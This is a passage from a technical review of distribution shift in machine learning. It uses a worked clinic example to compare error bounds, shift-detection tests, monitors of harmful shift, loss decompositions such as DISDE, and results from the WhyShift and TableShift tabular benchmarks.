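In the clinic example, we take the distance between a negative and a positive result to be 1 and ignore the penalty. For the redefined disease, the narrower definition gives S_cov = 0 and S_cpt = 0.25, the same as the older measure. When local doctors screen patients, the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%, so the plan has to pair 30% of the patients across results, an old negative with a new positive. Their probabilities of illness are 0.1 and 0.8, which makes S_cpt = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This is almost as high as for the redefined disease, even though P(y|x) hasn't changed, so a high S_cpt doesn't by itself show that the rule has changed.

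Their bound is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt.

The three constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change. The model's output can change by at most L_h per unit of distance between inputs. The loss can change by at most L′ per unit of change in the output and L per unit of change in the label. Under these conditions, the bound covers noisy labels, many classes and numerical predictions, which the older bounds mostly do not cover.

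The conditions are more restrictive than they look. A classifier that switches from "healthy" to "ill" at one exact value of a continuous marker has no finite L_h, so the bound applies to smooth scores, not hard decisions. For the logarithmic loss commonly used in training, L is about 4.6 and L′ is 100 if the predicted probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99. Even a small shift in the inputs then produces a very large bound. L_h is hard to compute for large neural networks, and Chen and Xia suggest applying the bound only to the last layer, with the representation as the input.

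In the clinic example, all three constants are 1 under the absolute loss, and the bounds compare as follows. In the last row, P(ill|positive) rises to 1, so the test becomes more reliable.

| Clinic case | Actual error | Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chen and Xia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
| Screening by local doctors | 18% | 78% | 45% | 66% |
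| Narrower definition | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| More reliable positives | 5% | 35% | 25% | 25% |

### Estimating the new bound from data

To estimate S_cpt, Chen and Xia pair the examples in the two samples and average the differences between their observed labels. This method needs labels from both source and target, and it counts label noise as shift. If nothing has changed at the clinic, two patients who both test positive still have different diagnoses 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two who test negative 18% of the time, so the estimate is 0.25 when the true value is zero. For the narrower definition, it is 0.40 instead of 0.25. Their theory accounts for this bias and bounds it, but at the clinic the bound is about 0.71 with no shift, too loose to be of much use. The bias disappears when the inputs fully determine the label.

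The estimate of S_cov has a different weakness. When there are many inputs, even samples from the same distribution look far apart, and this bias shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for N examples and d inputs. With 20 inputs, halving the bias takes about a million times as much data. They largely correct it by splitting each sample in two, measuring the distance between the halves, and using that to adjust the distance between source and target.

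Chen and Xia tested the method on data from a competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They used the 60 enzyme families that were easiest to fit as the source and each of the other 120 in turn as a target. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and they attribute the competitors' difficulties to large concept shift between families. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it may be right, because S_cpt is also affected by label noise and covariate shift, as in the clinic example.

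The bound and the test error were recorded repeatedly during training on two image benchmarks. The two moved together on ColoredMNIST, a set of digits with misleading colours. On PACS, which contains photographs and drawings of the same kinds of objects, the bound was much looser but followed the same trend.

In a simulation with ten inputs, their bound was tighter than that of Zhao and colleagues once the shifts were large. They take this as confirmation that undefined values of P(y|x) made the older bound loose. But the simulated inputs follow normal distributions, which cover the whole space in both source and target, so P(y|x) was well defined everywhere and the older bound must have been loose for some other reason.

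### What a bound can tell a user

A user with enough target labels to estimate S_cpt can also use them to measure the model's error rate directly. With 100 labeled examples, the standard error of that measurement is at most 5 percentage points. The measurement requires no Lipschitz constants, so the bound is useful at best for explaining the error.

Without target labels, a bound on the error can be based on an opinion about how much the rule has changed. Suppose the clinic's doctors are confident that the probability of illness has changed by at most 10 percentage points for either test result. If the mix of results is the same, the error is at most 25%, but this is guaranteed only if the doctors are right. The bound also ignores the direction of the change, so it rises just as much when the test has become more reliable as when it has become less reliable.

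A bound also cannot show whether retraining is worthwhile. Suppose P(ill|positive) falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and P(ill|negative) rises from 0.10 to 0.35. The average change is 0.25, the bound of Zhao and colleagues is 40%, and the model's actual error is 40%. All three figures are the same as for the narrower definition of the disease. Retraining would halve the error in that case, but it would gain nothing here because the old model is still the best one available.

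## Finding out which shift occurred and what it cost

A developer can try to measure what has changed instead of bounding the error. Unlabelled inputs from the target are enough to detect a change in P(x), but she needs labels to work out how much error each kind of shift has added.

### Tests on unlabelled inputs

A two-sample test measures how different two sets of inputs are and computes how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large (the p-value). For categorical inputs, the chi-squared test compares the counts in each category. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients tested positive before local doctors started screening, and 16 of the first 20 test positive afterward. The p-value is about 0.008, so the clinic could detect this shift within 20 patients. For a numerical input, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

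With many inputs, one option is to test each separately and allow for the extra chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 32 tests and an overall level of 5%, at least one p-value has to fall below 0.0016. Another option is a single test on all the inputs together, such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity κ that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

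MMD² = average κ within the source + average κ within the target − 2 × average κ between the two.

Shuffling the inputs between the two groups many times shows how large this figure gets when there is no shift.

The classifier that distinguishes source from target, used earlier to compute the importance weights, can also test for shift. The developer trains it on half of the pooled inputs and measures its accuracy on the other half. With equal numbers from source and target and no shift, it should be right 50% of the time. After the screening, the most accurate rule is to label positive tests "new" and negative ones "old", which is right 65% of the time. With no shift, accuracy on 100 held-out patients would be that far from 50% only about 0.4% of the time. People can also examine the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target.

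Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They simulated shifts using changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing images of one class. Most of the tests worked on a short summary of each image, and the best summary was the monitored model's own predicted probabilities. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on those probabilities detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for the source-or-target classifier. Large shifts were often detectable from 20 images, while small ones took 10,000 to reach a similar rate. Removing images of one class was especially hard to detect, with a detection rate of 7% at 200 images. Failure to detect a shift from a few hundred inputs is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

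### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A detected shift is also weak evidence of harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and evaluated it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the model's accuracy didn't fall. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, whose sixes lean at slightly different angles.

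At the clinic, tests on the inputs easily detect the shift caused by screening, which reduces accuracy only slightly. The change in the definition of the disease is far more harmful, but the impossibility argument shows that these tests can never detect it.

A shift in the inputs can also come from a fault in the software that prepares them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates such faults from changes in the population. If a bug records half of the clinic's positive results as negative, the share of positive tests drops from 50% to 25%, much as it did when the outbreak ended. But the error is now 30%, and fixing the bug brings it back to 15%. Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on old labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In their experiments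 with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

A developer who can get a few labels can check for harm more directly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that look most like the target and measuring the model's accuracy on those. This is a sensible way to use a few labels, but it doesn't measure the overall error. After the screening, the most target-like patients are the ones who test positive, and the model's error is 20% for them and 18% for everyone. The method also doesn't help when the inputs haven't changed, because no inputs then stand out as more target-like.

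### Monitors for harmful shift

Several methods are designed to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, still without target labels. They rely on disagreement between models that fit the source data about equally well. If these models disagree about a new input, at least one of them must be wrong, possibly the deployed one.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M, which gives a neural network a last layer that produces a range of plausible outputs instead of one. For each batch of new inputs, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this range and finds the set that differs most from the model's ordinary predictions. It raises an alarm if that difference is larger than in nearly all batches of source data. As the impossibility argument implies, D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift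 and the true labels.

In November 2026, some of the same researchers adapted the idea to tabular foundation models in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026). Their method, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the model to predict the correct labels of some source examples, called the anchor set, and to contradict the model's original predictions on a new batch. These aims conflict if the batch resembles the source, so the loss on the anchor set stays high. If the batch differs from the source, the model can do both and the loss falls, so an unusually low anchor loss triggers the alarm.

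CALD first runs the same procedure on 50 batches of source data to find out what counts as unusually low. With a threshold at the lowest 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because their learning rates were chosen using shifted data. A fixed rate gave similar detection on average, however. The proof that the anchor loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where it was checked. Still, the conflict between the two aims weakened under shift on nine of the ten, as expected from the argument.

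CALD was tested with TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, on 14 datasets. A shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 points. The table averages the published rates over seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. It compares CALD with MMD and with a simple monitor based on the model's highest predicted probability.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts | Silence without the Adult dataset |
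|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 50% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% | 38% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% | 52% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 20% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CALD offers the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. It is clearly better than MMD, which raises an alarm for almost any shift. Its lead over the simple monitor comes entirely from the Adult dataset, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet the simple monitor always raised an alarm and CALD never did.

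CALD responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, whereas accuracy depends only on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. In a simulation, detection stayed near chance when the inputs moved slightly in a way that did not reduce accuracy, but larger harmless movements triggered it. CALD does not cover pure prior probability shift, concept shift or engineering errors, so it does not apply to two of the three changes at the clinic.

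### Testing each distribution with DetectShift

Once the developer has some target labels, she can test directly for each kind of change. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer five separate tests under the name DetectShift. The tests cover the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x). These are the same five distributions as in the drift map of Webb and colleagues, but DetectShift replaces the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL = Σ Q(z) ln[Q(z)/P(z)]. This is zero when the distributions match, and it adds up neatly:

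KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y).

Suppose two changes happen at the clinic at once. Screening by local doctors raises the share of positive tests to 80%, and the narrower definition lowers P(ill|positive) to 0.3, while P(ill|negative) stays at 0.1. The total divergence is 0.66, of which 0.19 comes from the change in test results and 0.47 from the change in the probability of illness given the test result. If we instead split the same total into the illness rate and the test results within each diagnosis, 0.08 comes from the first and 0.58 from the second.

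DetectShift estimates these figures by training three classifiers to distinguish source from target examples, using inputs and labels together, inputs alone, and labels alone. If there are few possible labels, counting them can replace the third classifier. Each classifier's odds give the ratio Q/P, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over held-out target examples gives the divergence. Subtracting the input divergence or the label divergence from the joint divergence gives the two conditional terms.

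DetectShift gets each p-value by comparing its estimate with the values the same calculation gives on data without the shift being tested. For the joint distribution, P(x) and P(y), it creates such data by shuffling which examples count as source and which as target. For P(x|y), it shuffles only among examples with the same label. It can't do the same for P(y|x), because two examples rarely have exactly the same inputs. Instead, it fits a model of P(y|x) to the pooled data and replaces the target labels with random draws from that model.

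The false-alarm guarantee for P(y|x) therefore depends on how accurate the fitted model is. If the clinic's model estimates P(ill|positive) at 0.78 when the true figure is 0.80, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rises from 5% to about 25% with 100 positive patients, and to over 80% with 2,500. These are worst cases, but they show why a small p-value from a large sample may reflect a slightly wrong model instead of a concept shift.

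Maia Polo and colleagues tested DetectShift on images and product reviews, changing only the label frequencies. It found changes in every distribution except P(x|y), which is the correct pattern for prior probability shift, while the competing tests missed the change in P(y|x). DetectShift also worked much better with many inputs than the total variation distance, which was about as powerful with four inputs as DetectShift was with 400.

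They also applied it to credit records from Brazil, where the label was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months. The inputs drifted steadily from August 2019. From February 2020, when the three-month window began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the total shift came from changes in P(y) and P(y|x). They suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates may explain this.

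In another experiment, they mixed handwritten digits from a second collection into the target. The tests detected a change in P(x) but not in P(y|x), so they applied importance weighting, and accuracy improved. That decision was reasonable, but failing to detect concept shift doesn't rule it out, especially with only about 310 images in each test set.

DetectShift doesn't measure harm, since the divergence of P(y|x) is also positive when a test becomes more reliable and the model makes fewer mistakes. A developer can detect harm by monitoring the loss. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that pushes the average loss too far above its normal level, and tests for this repeatedly during use. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, and it can be delayed because the average covers the whole period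 so far. If the clinic has seen 1,000 patients with an error rate of 15% and the rate then jumps to 58%, the running average takes another 132 patients to pass 20%.

### DISDE: splitting the loss into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method called DISDE (short for "distribution shift decomposition"), which divides a rise in a model's loss into the part due to changes in the inputs and the part due to changes in the rule relating inputs to labels.

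Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the source rule, and r_Q(x) the same under the target rule. To measure the effect of the rule alone, one should compare the two on the same inputs. But r_P(x) is undefined where the source has no examples, and r_Q(x) where the target has none. DISDE therefore compares them on a shared distribution S, which favours inputs that are common on both sides:

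s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

At the clinic, positive tests rose from 50% to 80%, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8/1.3 = 0.308 for positives and 0.5 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.143 for negatives. Dividing each value by their sum makes positives 68.3% of the shared distribution.

Nobody can sample patients from S directly, but an auxiliary classifier can supply weights for the real ones. The classifier estimates π(x), the probability that an input x came from the target, given equal numbers from each side. Source examples get a weight proportional to π(x), and target examples get one proportional to 1 − π(x). For positives, π is 0.8/1.3 = 0.615, so a positive source patient gets a weight of 0.615 and a positive target patient gets 0.385. For negatives, the weights are 0.286 and 0.714. Examples whose origin is easy to predict get little weight. Unlike ordinary importance weights, these can't exceed 1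 before normalisation, which helps keep the estimates stable.

The rise in loss is then the sum of three differences, where E stands for an average over the distribution in its subscript:

R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + (E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P]) + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

Under the old rule, the clinic's model is wrong for 20% of positives and 10% of negatives, so its error on the shared distribution is 16.8%. Under the new rule, it is wrong for 70% of positives and still 10% of negatives, or 51.0% on the shared distribution. The full error rises from 15% to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58%, and the 43 points divide as follows (apart from rounding):

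| Part of the loss | Difference | Points at the clinic | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the familiar hard cases | E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P] | 1.8 | Reweight the source data |
| Changed rule | E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P] | 34.1 | Collect new labels, or record more inputs |
| Cases rare or absent in the source | E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q] | 7.0 | Collect labelled examples of those cases |

Most of the damage is correctly attributed to the changed rule. The clinic would need few labels to find this out. With 100 diagnosed patients from the target and plenty of old data, the standard error of the 34.1 points is only about 4 points.

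The 7.0 points are harder to interpret. Positive tests were never rare at the clinic, so the suggested remedy, collecting examples of unfamiliar patients, seems a poor fit. The figure is large because it measures the effect of the extra positives under the new rule, and the model is usually wrong about positives under that rule. If the rule hadn't changed, the figure would have been 1.2 points. The remedy makes more sense for the "unclear" results from the new testing device. No old patient had one, so the shared distribution gives them no weight.

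The 34.1 points also don't equal the gain from retraining. The best classifier for the new situation classifies everybody as healthy and has an error of 26%, so retraining can recover 32 points. If P(ill|positive) had fallen only to 0.6, the changed rule would have accounted for 13.7 points, none of which retraining would have recovered. The changed-rule term can also be zero when the rule has changed, as in the earlier case where both probabilities of illness fell but the error stayed at 15%. DetectShift can find such a change, but DISDE reports no increase in loss from it unless the loss depends on the predicted probabilities.

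### DISDE on census and satellite data

Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment from 2018 US census data for West Virginia and applied it to Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Using DISDE, they attributed 6.29 points of the drop to a change in how the features relate to employment, 0.78 to a larger share of hard cases and 1.35 to cases that were rare in West Virginia. The standard errors were about 1 point for the first estimate and 0.7 for the other two.

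The researchers had created this shift on purpose by leaving out education, which differs between the two states and affects employment. Education played the same role as age at the clinic after the university opened. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training on Maryland's labels. DISDE showed that the rule had changed but couldn't identify the missing variable, so an analyst would have had to think of education herself.

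In a second study, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. DISDE attributed 17.21 points of the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar cases and almost none to the other sources of shift. Training on people of all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%.

When young people were only overrepresented, hard cases accounted for 2.03 points and rare cases for 5.15. Cai and colleagues took the rise in the hard-case figure as a sign that reweighting might be enough, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. However, the larger figure for rare cases was a reason to collect more data. They acknowledge that the division between hard and rare cases can be somewhat arbitrary.

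DISDE can also use something other than the raw inputs, such as a neural network's representation of them. In a study of land use in satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that makes source and target representations hard to tell apart. The source images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, and the mix of regions also differed.

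| Training method | More of the hard cases | Changed rule | Rare or absent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

DANN greatly reduced the loss from changed inputs, as designed. But the link between representations and labels became less stable, and accuracy on the target was no better. Zhao and colleagues described this danger in theory. Because both models were given the same images with the same labels, the result also suggests that "concept shift" in a decomposition may be a property of the representation.

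### Subgroups and single variables

An average drop of 2 points might be a drop of 20 points for a tenth of the patients and none for the rest. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more than a chosen amount of performance, separately for covariate shift and for changes in P(y|x). If one has, they run a second round of tests to look for a few variables that could explain the loss.

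In the second round, the method keeps a set of variables as a possible explanation if the test fails to reject it. With a small sample, the test rejects few explanations, so a long list may only reflect a lack of data. Singh and colleagues leave it to an expert to identify the real cause.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, focus on changes in P(y|x). They treat diagnosis as selecting the few inputs whose relationship with the label has changed, and report that this needs few samples from the target distribution. A short list of suspect inputs would show a developer where to look, which the single figure from DISDE doesn't.

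### The choice of reference

Singh and colleagues change the inputs first and then the rule, without using a shared distribution, so they measure the effect of the new rule on target inputs. At the clinic, this method attributes 3 points of the damage to the inputs and 40 to the rule. Changing the rule first attributes 18 points to the inputs and 25 to the rule. Both divisions are correct. They differ because positive tests became both more common and less reliable, and these changes do more damage together than separately. Each method assigns the joint damage differently.

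| Reference for the changed rule | Inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Target inputs | 3.0 | 40.0 |
| Source inputs | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| DISDE's shared distribution | 8.9 | 34.1 |
| Shared distribution proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x) | 7.3 | 35.7 |
| Average of the two orders | 10.5 | 32.5 |

Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions weren't very sensitive to the choice of shared distribution. That holds here for the formulas in the table, but not for another of their options, which excludes inputs whose frequencies differ by more than a chosen factor. A factor of two would exclude the clinic's negative tests, which fell from 50% to 20%. The change in the rule would then account for 50 points and the change in the inputs for −7.

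### Causal graphs and Shapley values

The last row of the table is an example of a Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint result among the players in a cooperative game. Each player receives the change it causes by joining, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the parts of a causal graph.

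The user supplies a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes, and these mechanisms are the players. Importance weighting estimates how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed. With k mechanisms there are 2^k combinations, so large graphs need approximations.

This method gives a finer breakdown than DISDE. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwestern United States, after removing some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. They then applied the model to hospitals in the South, using data from only 250 patients there. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. Adding older patients to the Midwestern data reduced the loss of performance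 by 36.6%, which was better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients or on the merged data.

The method assumes that the graph is correct and that every variable in it is recorded. Zhang and colleagues use an example with two normally distributed variables to show why the graph matters. In one version, the label causes the input, and the label's average shifts. In the other, the input causes the label, and the input's average shifts. The loss rises by the same amount in both versions, but for different reasons.

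The end of the clinic's outbreak shows how misleading the wrong graph can be. If the arrow runs from disease to test result, the lower illness rate accounts for all 2.5 points of extra error, because P(x|y) hasn't changed. If the arrow is reversed, the change in test results accounts for −9.1 points and the change in P(y|x) for 11.5. The clinic would think that it had suffered a serious concept shift, partly offset by a favorable change in its patients. DISDE gives a similar breakdown if it compares test results, but attributes all the extra error to the labels if it compares label frequencies.

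In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) object that the causal mechanisms cannot be fully known in practice. Their alternative needs neither a causal graph nor target labels. It uses optimal transport to find a likely source version of each target input, then swaps features back to their source values in different combinations. Shapley values divide the estimated change in performance among the features. This could help locate a dirty camera lens, but the estimate depends on assumptions about the shift.

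Labelled data from before and after the outbreak would help the clinic choose a graph. DetectShift should find that P(x|y) has stayed the same while the other distributions have changed. A single change in the illness rate explains this more simply than simultaneous changes in the test results and the rule. When screening and a new definition are introduced together, all five distributions change, so the clinic has to rely on what it knows about how the data were generated.

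## How much of the loss in real tabular data comes from concept shift

The clinic example is invented, so it can't show how often concept shift causes models to lose accuracy in practice. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as census or accident records). They found that in most cases where models do badly, a changed rule accounts for most of the lost accuracy. That is probably true of the data they used, but their measure covers more than strict concept shift, and the headline percentage is less certain than it looks.

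### The WhyShift experiment

The WhyShift benchmark has five datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and their tasks are to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are for predicting whether a traffic accident is severe and whether a taxi ride lasts at least 30 minutes. The researchers trained models on one state, city or year and tested them on others. They compared 22 methods, from logistic regression and XGBoost to methods built for robustness, rare classes or fairness. They tried 200 settings of each method for each pair of training and test data, more than 86,000 configurations in total.

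To explain the losses, they applied DISDE to the best-tuned XGBoost model for each pair. DISDE compares errors under the old and new rules on inputs common to source and target. The table gives their results for seven pairs. The points lost to the changed rule are the drop multiplied by the share. R² measures how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across the configurations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

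| Task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed rule | Points from changed rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 0.38 |
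| Accident severity | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.84 |

The last pair is a test with a known answer. Liu and colleagues split people at age 25, drew 80% of the source from the younger group, and reversed the proportions in the target. Age is one of the model's inputs, so this selection changes P(x) but not P(y|x). DISDE correctly attributed none of the loss to a change in P(y|x). Covariate shift can still cause a large loss, since the 11 points lost here are more than the income model lost in Puerto Rico.

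The researchers picked these seven pairs to span a wide range of concept shift, so the table can't show what is typical. They counted pairs to find that out.

### 80%, 87% or 70%

In the paper's introduction, Liu and colleagues attribute the loss "primarily" to the changed rule in 80% of 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, but they give no threshold for "primarily". In the body of the paper, the changed rule accounts for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. If "primarily" means more than half, the figure should be 87.2%. A figure of 80% would fit a cutoff between 50% and 60%. In a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, co-author Namkoong repeats the 80% without a threshold.

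The number of pairs is also doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives 169 as the number of all possible pairs in the main settings, which matches the sum of three survey tasks with 50 targets each, 13 states for accidents, three cities for taxis and three other years for New York. But not all 169 pairs can have lost more than 8 points, because New York lost only 6.4 between 2010 and 2017. The percentages don't fit 169 pairs either, because 147 pairs above the 50% mark would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%, not the reported 87.2%. The only totals up to 169 that give both 87.2% and 70.2% are 47, 94 and 141. The percentages therefore probably describe a smaller group of pairs, perhaps as few as 47, unless they cover all 22 settings in the full benchmark.

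The pairs are far from independent. All 50 income pairs in the main settings have California as their source, so if Californian incomes follow unusual rules, every one of those pairs will show a concept shift. Whether a pair passes a threshold also depends on the method. When screening and the new definition coincided at the clinic, the changed rule's share of the loss ranged from 58% to 93%, depending on the reference, so it would always pass a 50% threshold but could miss one of 60%.

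The November 2024 revision of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations. Concept shift is still the most common kind of shift, though the abstract gives no percentage.

### What counts as a changed rule

DISDE separates changes in P(x) from changes in P(y|x), and prior probability shift changes both. Some of what WhyShift counts as concept shift may therefore be a change in how common each label is, which a developer can correct for without labelling new cases.

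Puerto Rico is a good candidate for concept shift. In the income data, 41.1% of Californians earn at least $50,000, compared with 10.6% of Puerto Ricans. The XGBoost model trained in California classified 71.8% of the Puerto Ricans correctly. If the test sample had the same mix of incomes, predicting "under $50,000" for everyone would have been correct for 89.4% of them.

If the whole change were a prior probability shift, the label weights would be 0.106/0.411 = 0.26 for high incomes and 0.894/0.589 = 1.52 for low ones. The model should then predict a high income only when its original probability is above 85%. Published income statistics would be enough to make this correction. The assumption can't be exactly right, because Puerto Rico's economy differs from California's in more than its share of high earners. But none of the 22 methods uses the target's label frequencies, so the experiment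 doesn't show how much of the 9.2 points the correction would recover.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that a model's accuracy on target data rises almost linearly with its accuracy on source data, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". If this pattern held everywhere, a developer could choose among models using source data alone, because the most accurate model on source data would also be the most accurate on target data.

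Liu and colleagues found that the relationship held much better when changes in the inputs caused most of the loss. R² was 0.84 for the young and old Californians and 0.75 for New York over time, but at most 0.51 for the other five pairs and only 0.19 for Puerto Rico.

The four possible classifiers at the clinic show why:

| Classifier | Source accuracy | After screening by local doctors | After the narrower definition |
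|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 85% | 82% | 60% |
| Call everyone healthy | 55% | 34% | 80% |
| Call everyone ill | 45% | 66% | 20% |
| Reverse the test | 15% | 18% | 40% |

After the screening, the best and worst classifiers are still the best and worst, and a straight line fitted to the four points has an R² of 0.68. After the narrower definition, R² is 0.20. The old diagnoses followed the test, so the models were right to learn that relationship, but the better a model had learned it, the further its performance could fall once the relationship no longer held.

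The connection is weaker than the contrast between 0.84 and 0.19 suggests. All of the taxi model's loss came from the changed rule, yet its R² was still 0.51, while the accident model, with 60% of its loss from the changed rule, had the lowest R². The plots also include configurations with source accuracy too low for any developer to consider, and R² over all configurations is not the same as R² among the good ones.

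Still, choosing a model was clearly harder under concept shift. The ranking of methods varied a lot from one source-target pair to another. Decision-tree ensembles did well on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy from source to target as other methods, so their advantage seems to come from fitting the source better. Methods for rare classes and for fairness did about as well as plain XGBoost, which they use as their base model.

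Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution within a set distance of the source, performed erratically. Namkoong reports that these worst-case distributions didn't resemble the real targets, which would explain why preparing for them helped so little. According to the 2024 revision, the type of underlying model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the set of distributions DRO guards against. Choosing settings on labelled target data instead of source data substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles.

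### English proficiency and 250 labels

To investigate the Puerto Rican result, the researchers fitted one income model to Californian data and another to Puerto Rican data, weighting both towards inputs common to the two places. They then used a small decision tree to find the people on whom the models disagreed most. With XGBoost models, these were college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full-time in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

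Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The benchmark's inputs don't include language, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the original survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. (The accuracies in their plot give slightly smaller drops of 9.6 points before the addition, from 81.4% to 71.8%, and 1.8 after, from 81.5% to 79.7%.) Target accuracy improved for all 22 methods. The same addition brought no significant improvement for South Dakota.

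Like age in the clinic example, language was a missing variable, and recording it made the model much more accurate. This doesn't prove that language explains the difference in incomes. In California, people who speak little English probably tend to earn less, so a Californian model that includes language would predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans. Since nearly nine in ten Puerto Ricans do earn less than $50,000, its accuracy would rise whatever the cause of their low pay. Any other trait that is associated with low income in California and common in Puerto Rico might have worked too. Even the improved model is almost 10 points less accurate than predicting a low income for everybody.

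The South Dakota result is consistent with either explanation. Most people there speak English, so the new variable can neither explain their incomes nor distinguish them from other people. A developer who tested the variable only in South Dakota would have dropped it, even though it improved performance by 8 points elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled Puerto Ricans to the Californian training data, either at random or only from the group on which the models disagreed. The targeted labels raised accuracy more than the random ones across five standard methods. Liu and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the comparison overstates the advantage of targeting because finding the group also required labelled Puerto Rican data, for which they had a sample of 4,000 people. A developer who could get only 250 labels would have to use some of them to find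 the group.

### TableShift and the role of label frequencies

A second benchmark from the same year points to a different cause. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. It included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.25 percentage points for predicting income in a different region to 34.5 for predicting students' answers at new schools.

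The two benchmarks' results on methods agree. In TableShift, no method consistently beat the standard ones. Methods designed for robustness sometimes reduced the accuracy gap between source and target, but partly by lowering accuracy on the source, which does not improve accuracy on the target.

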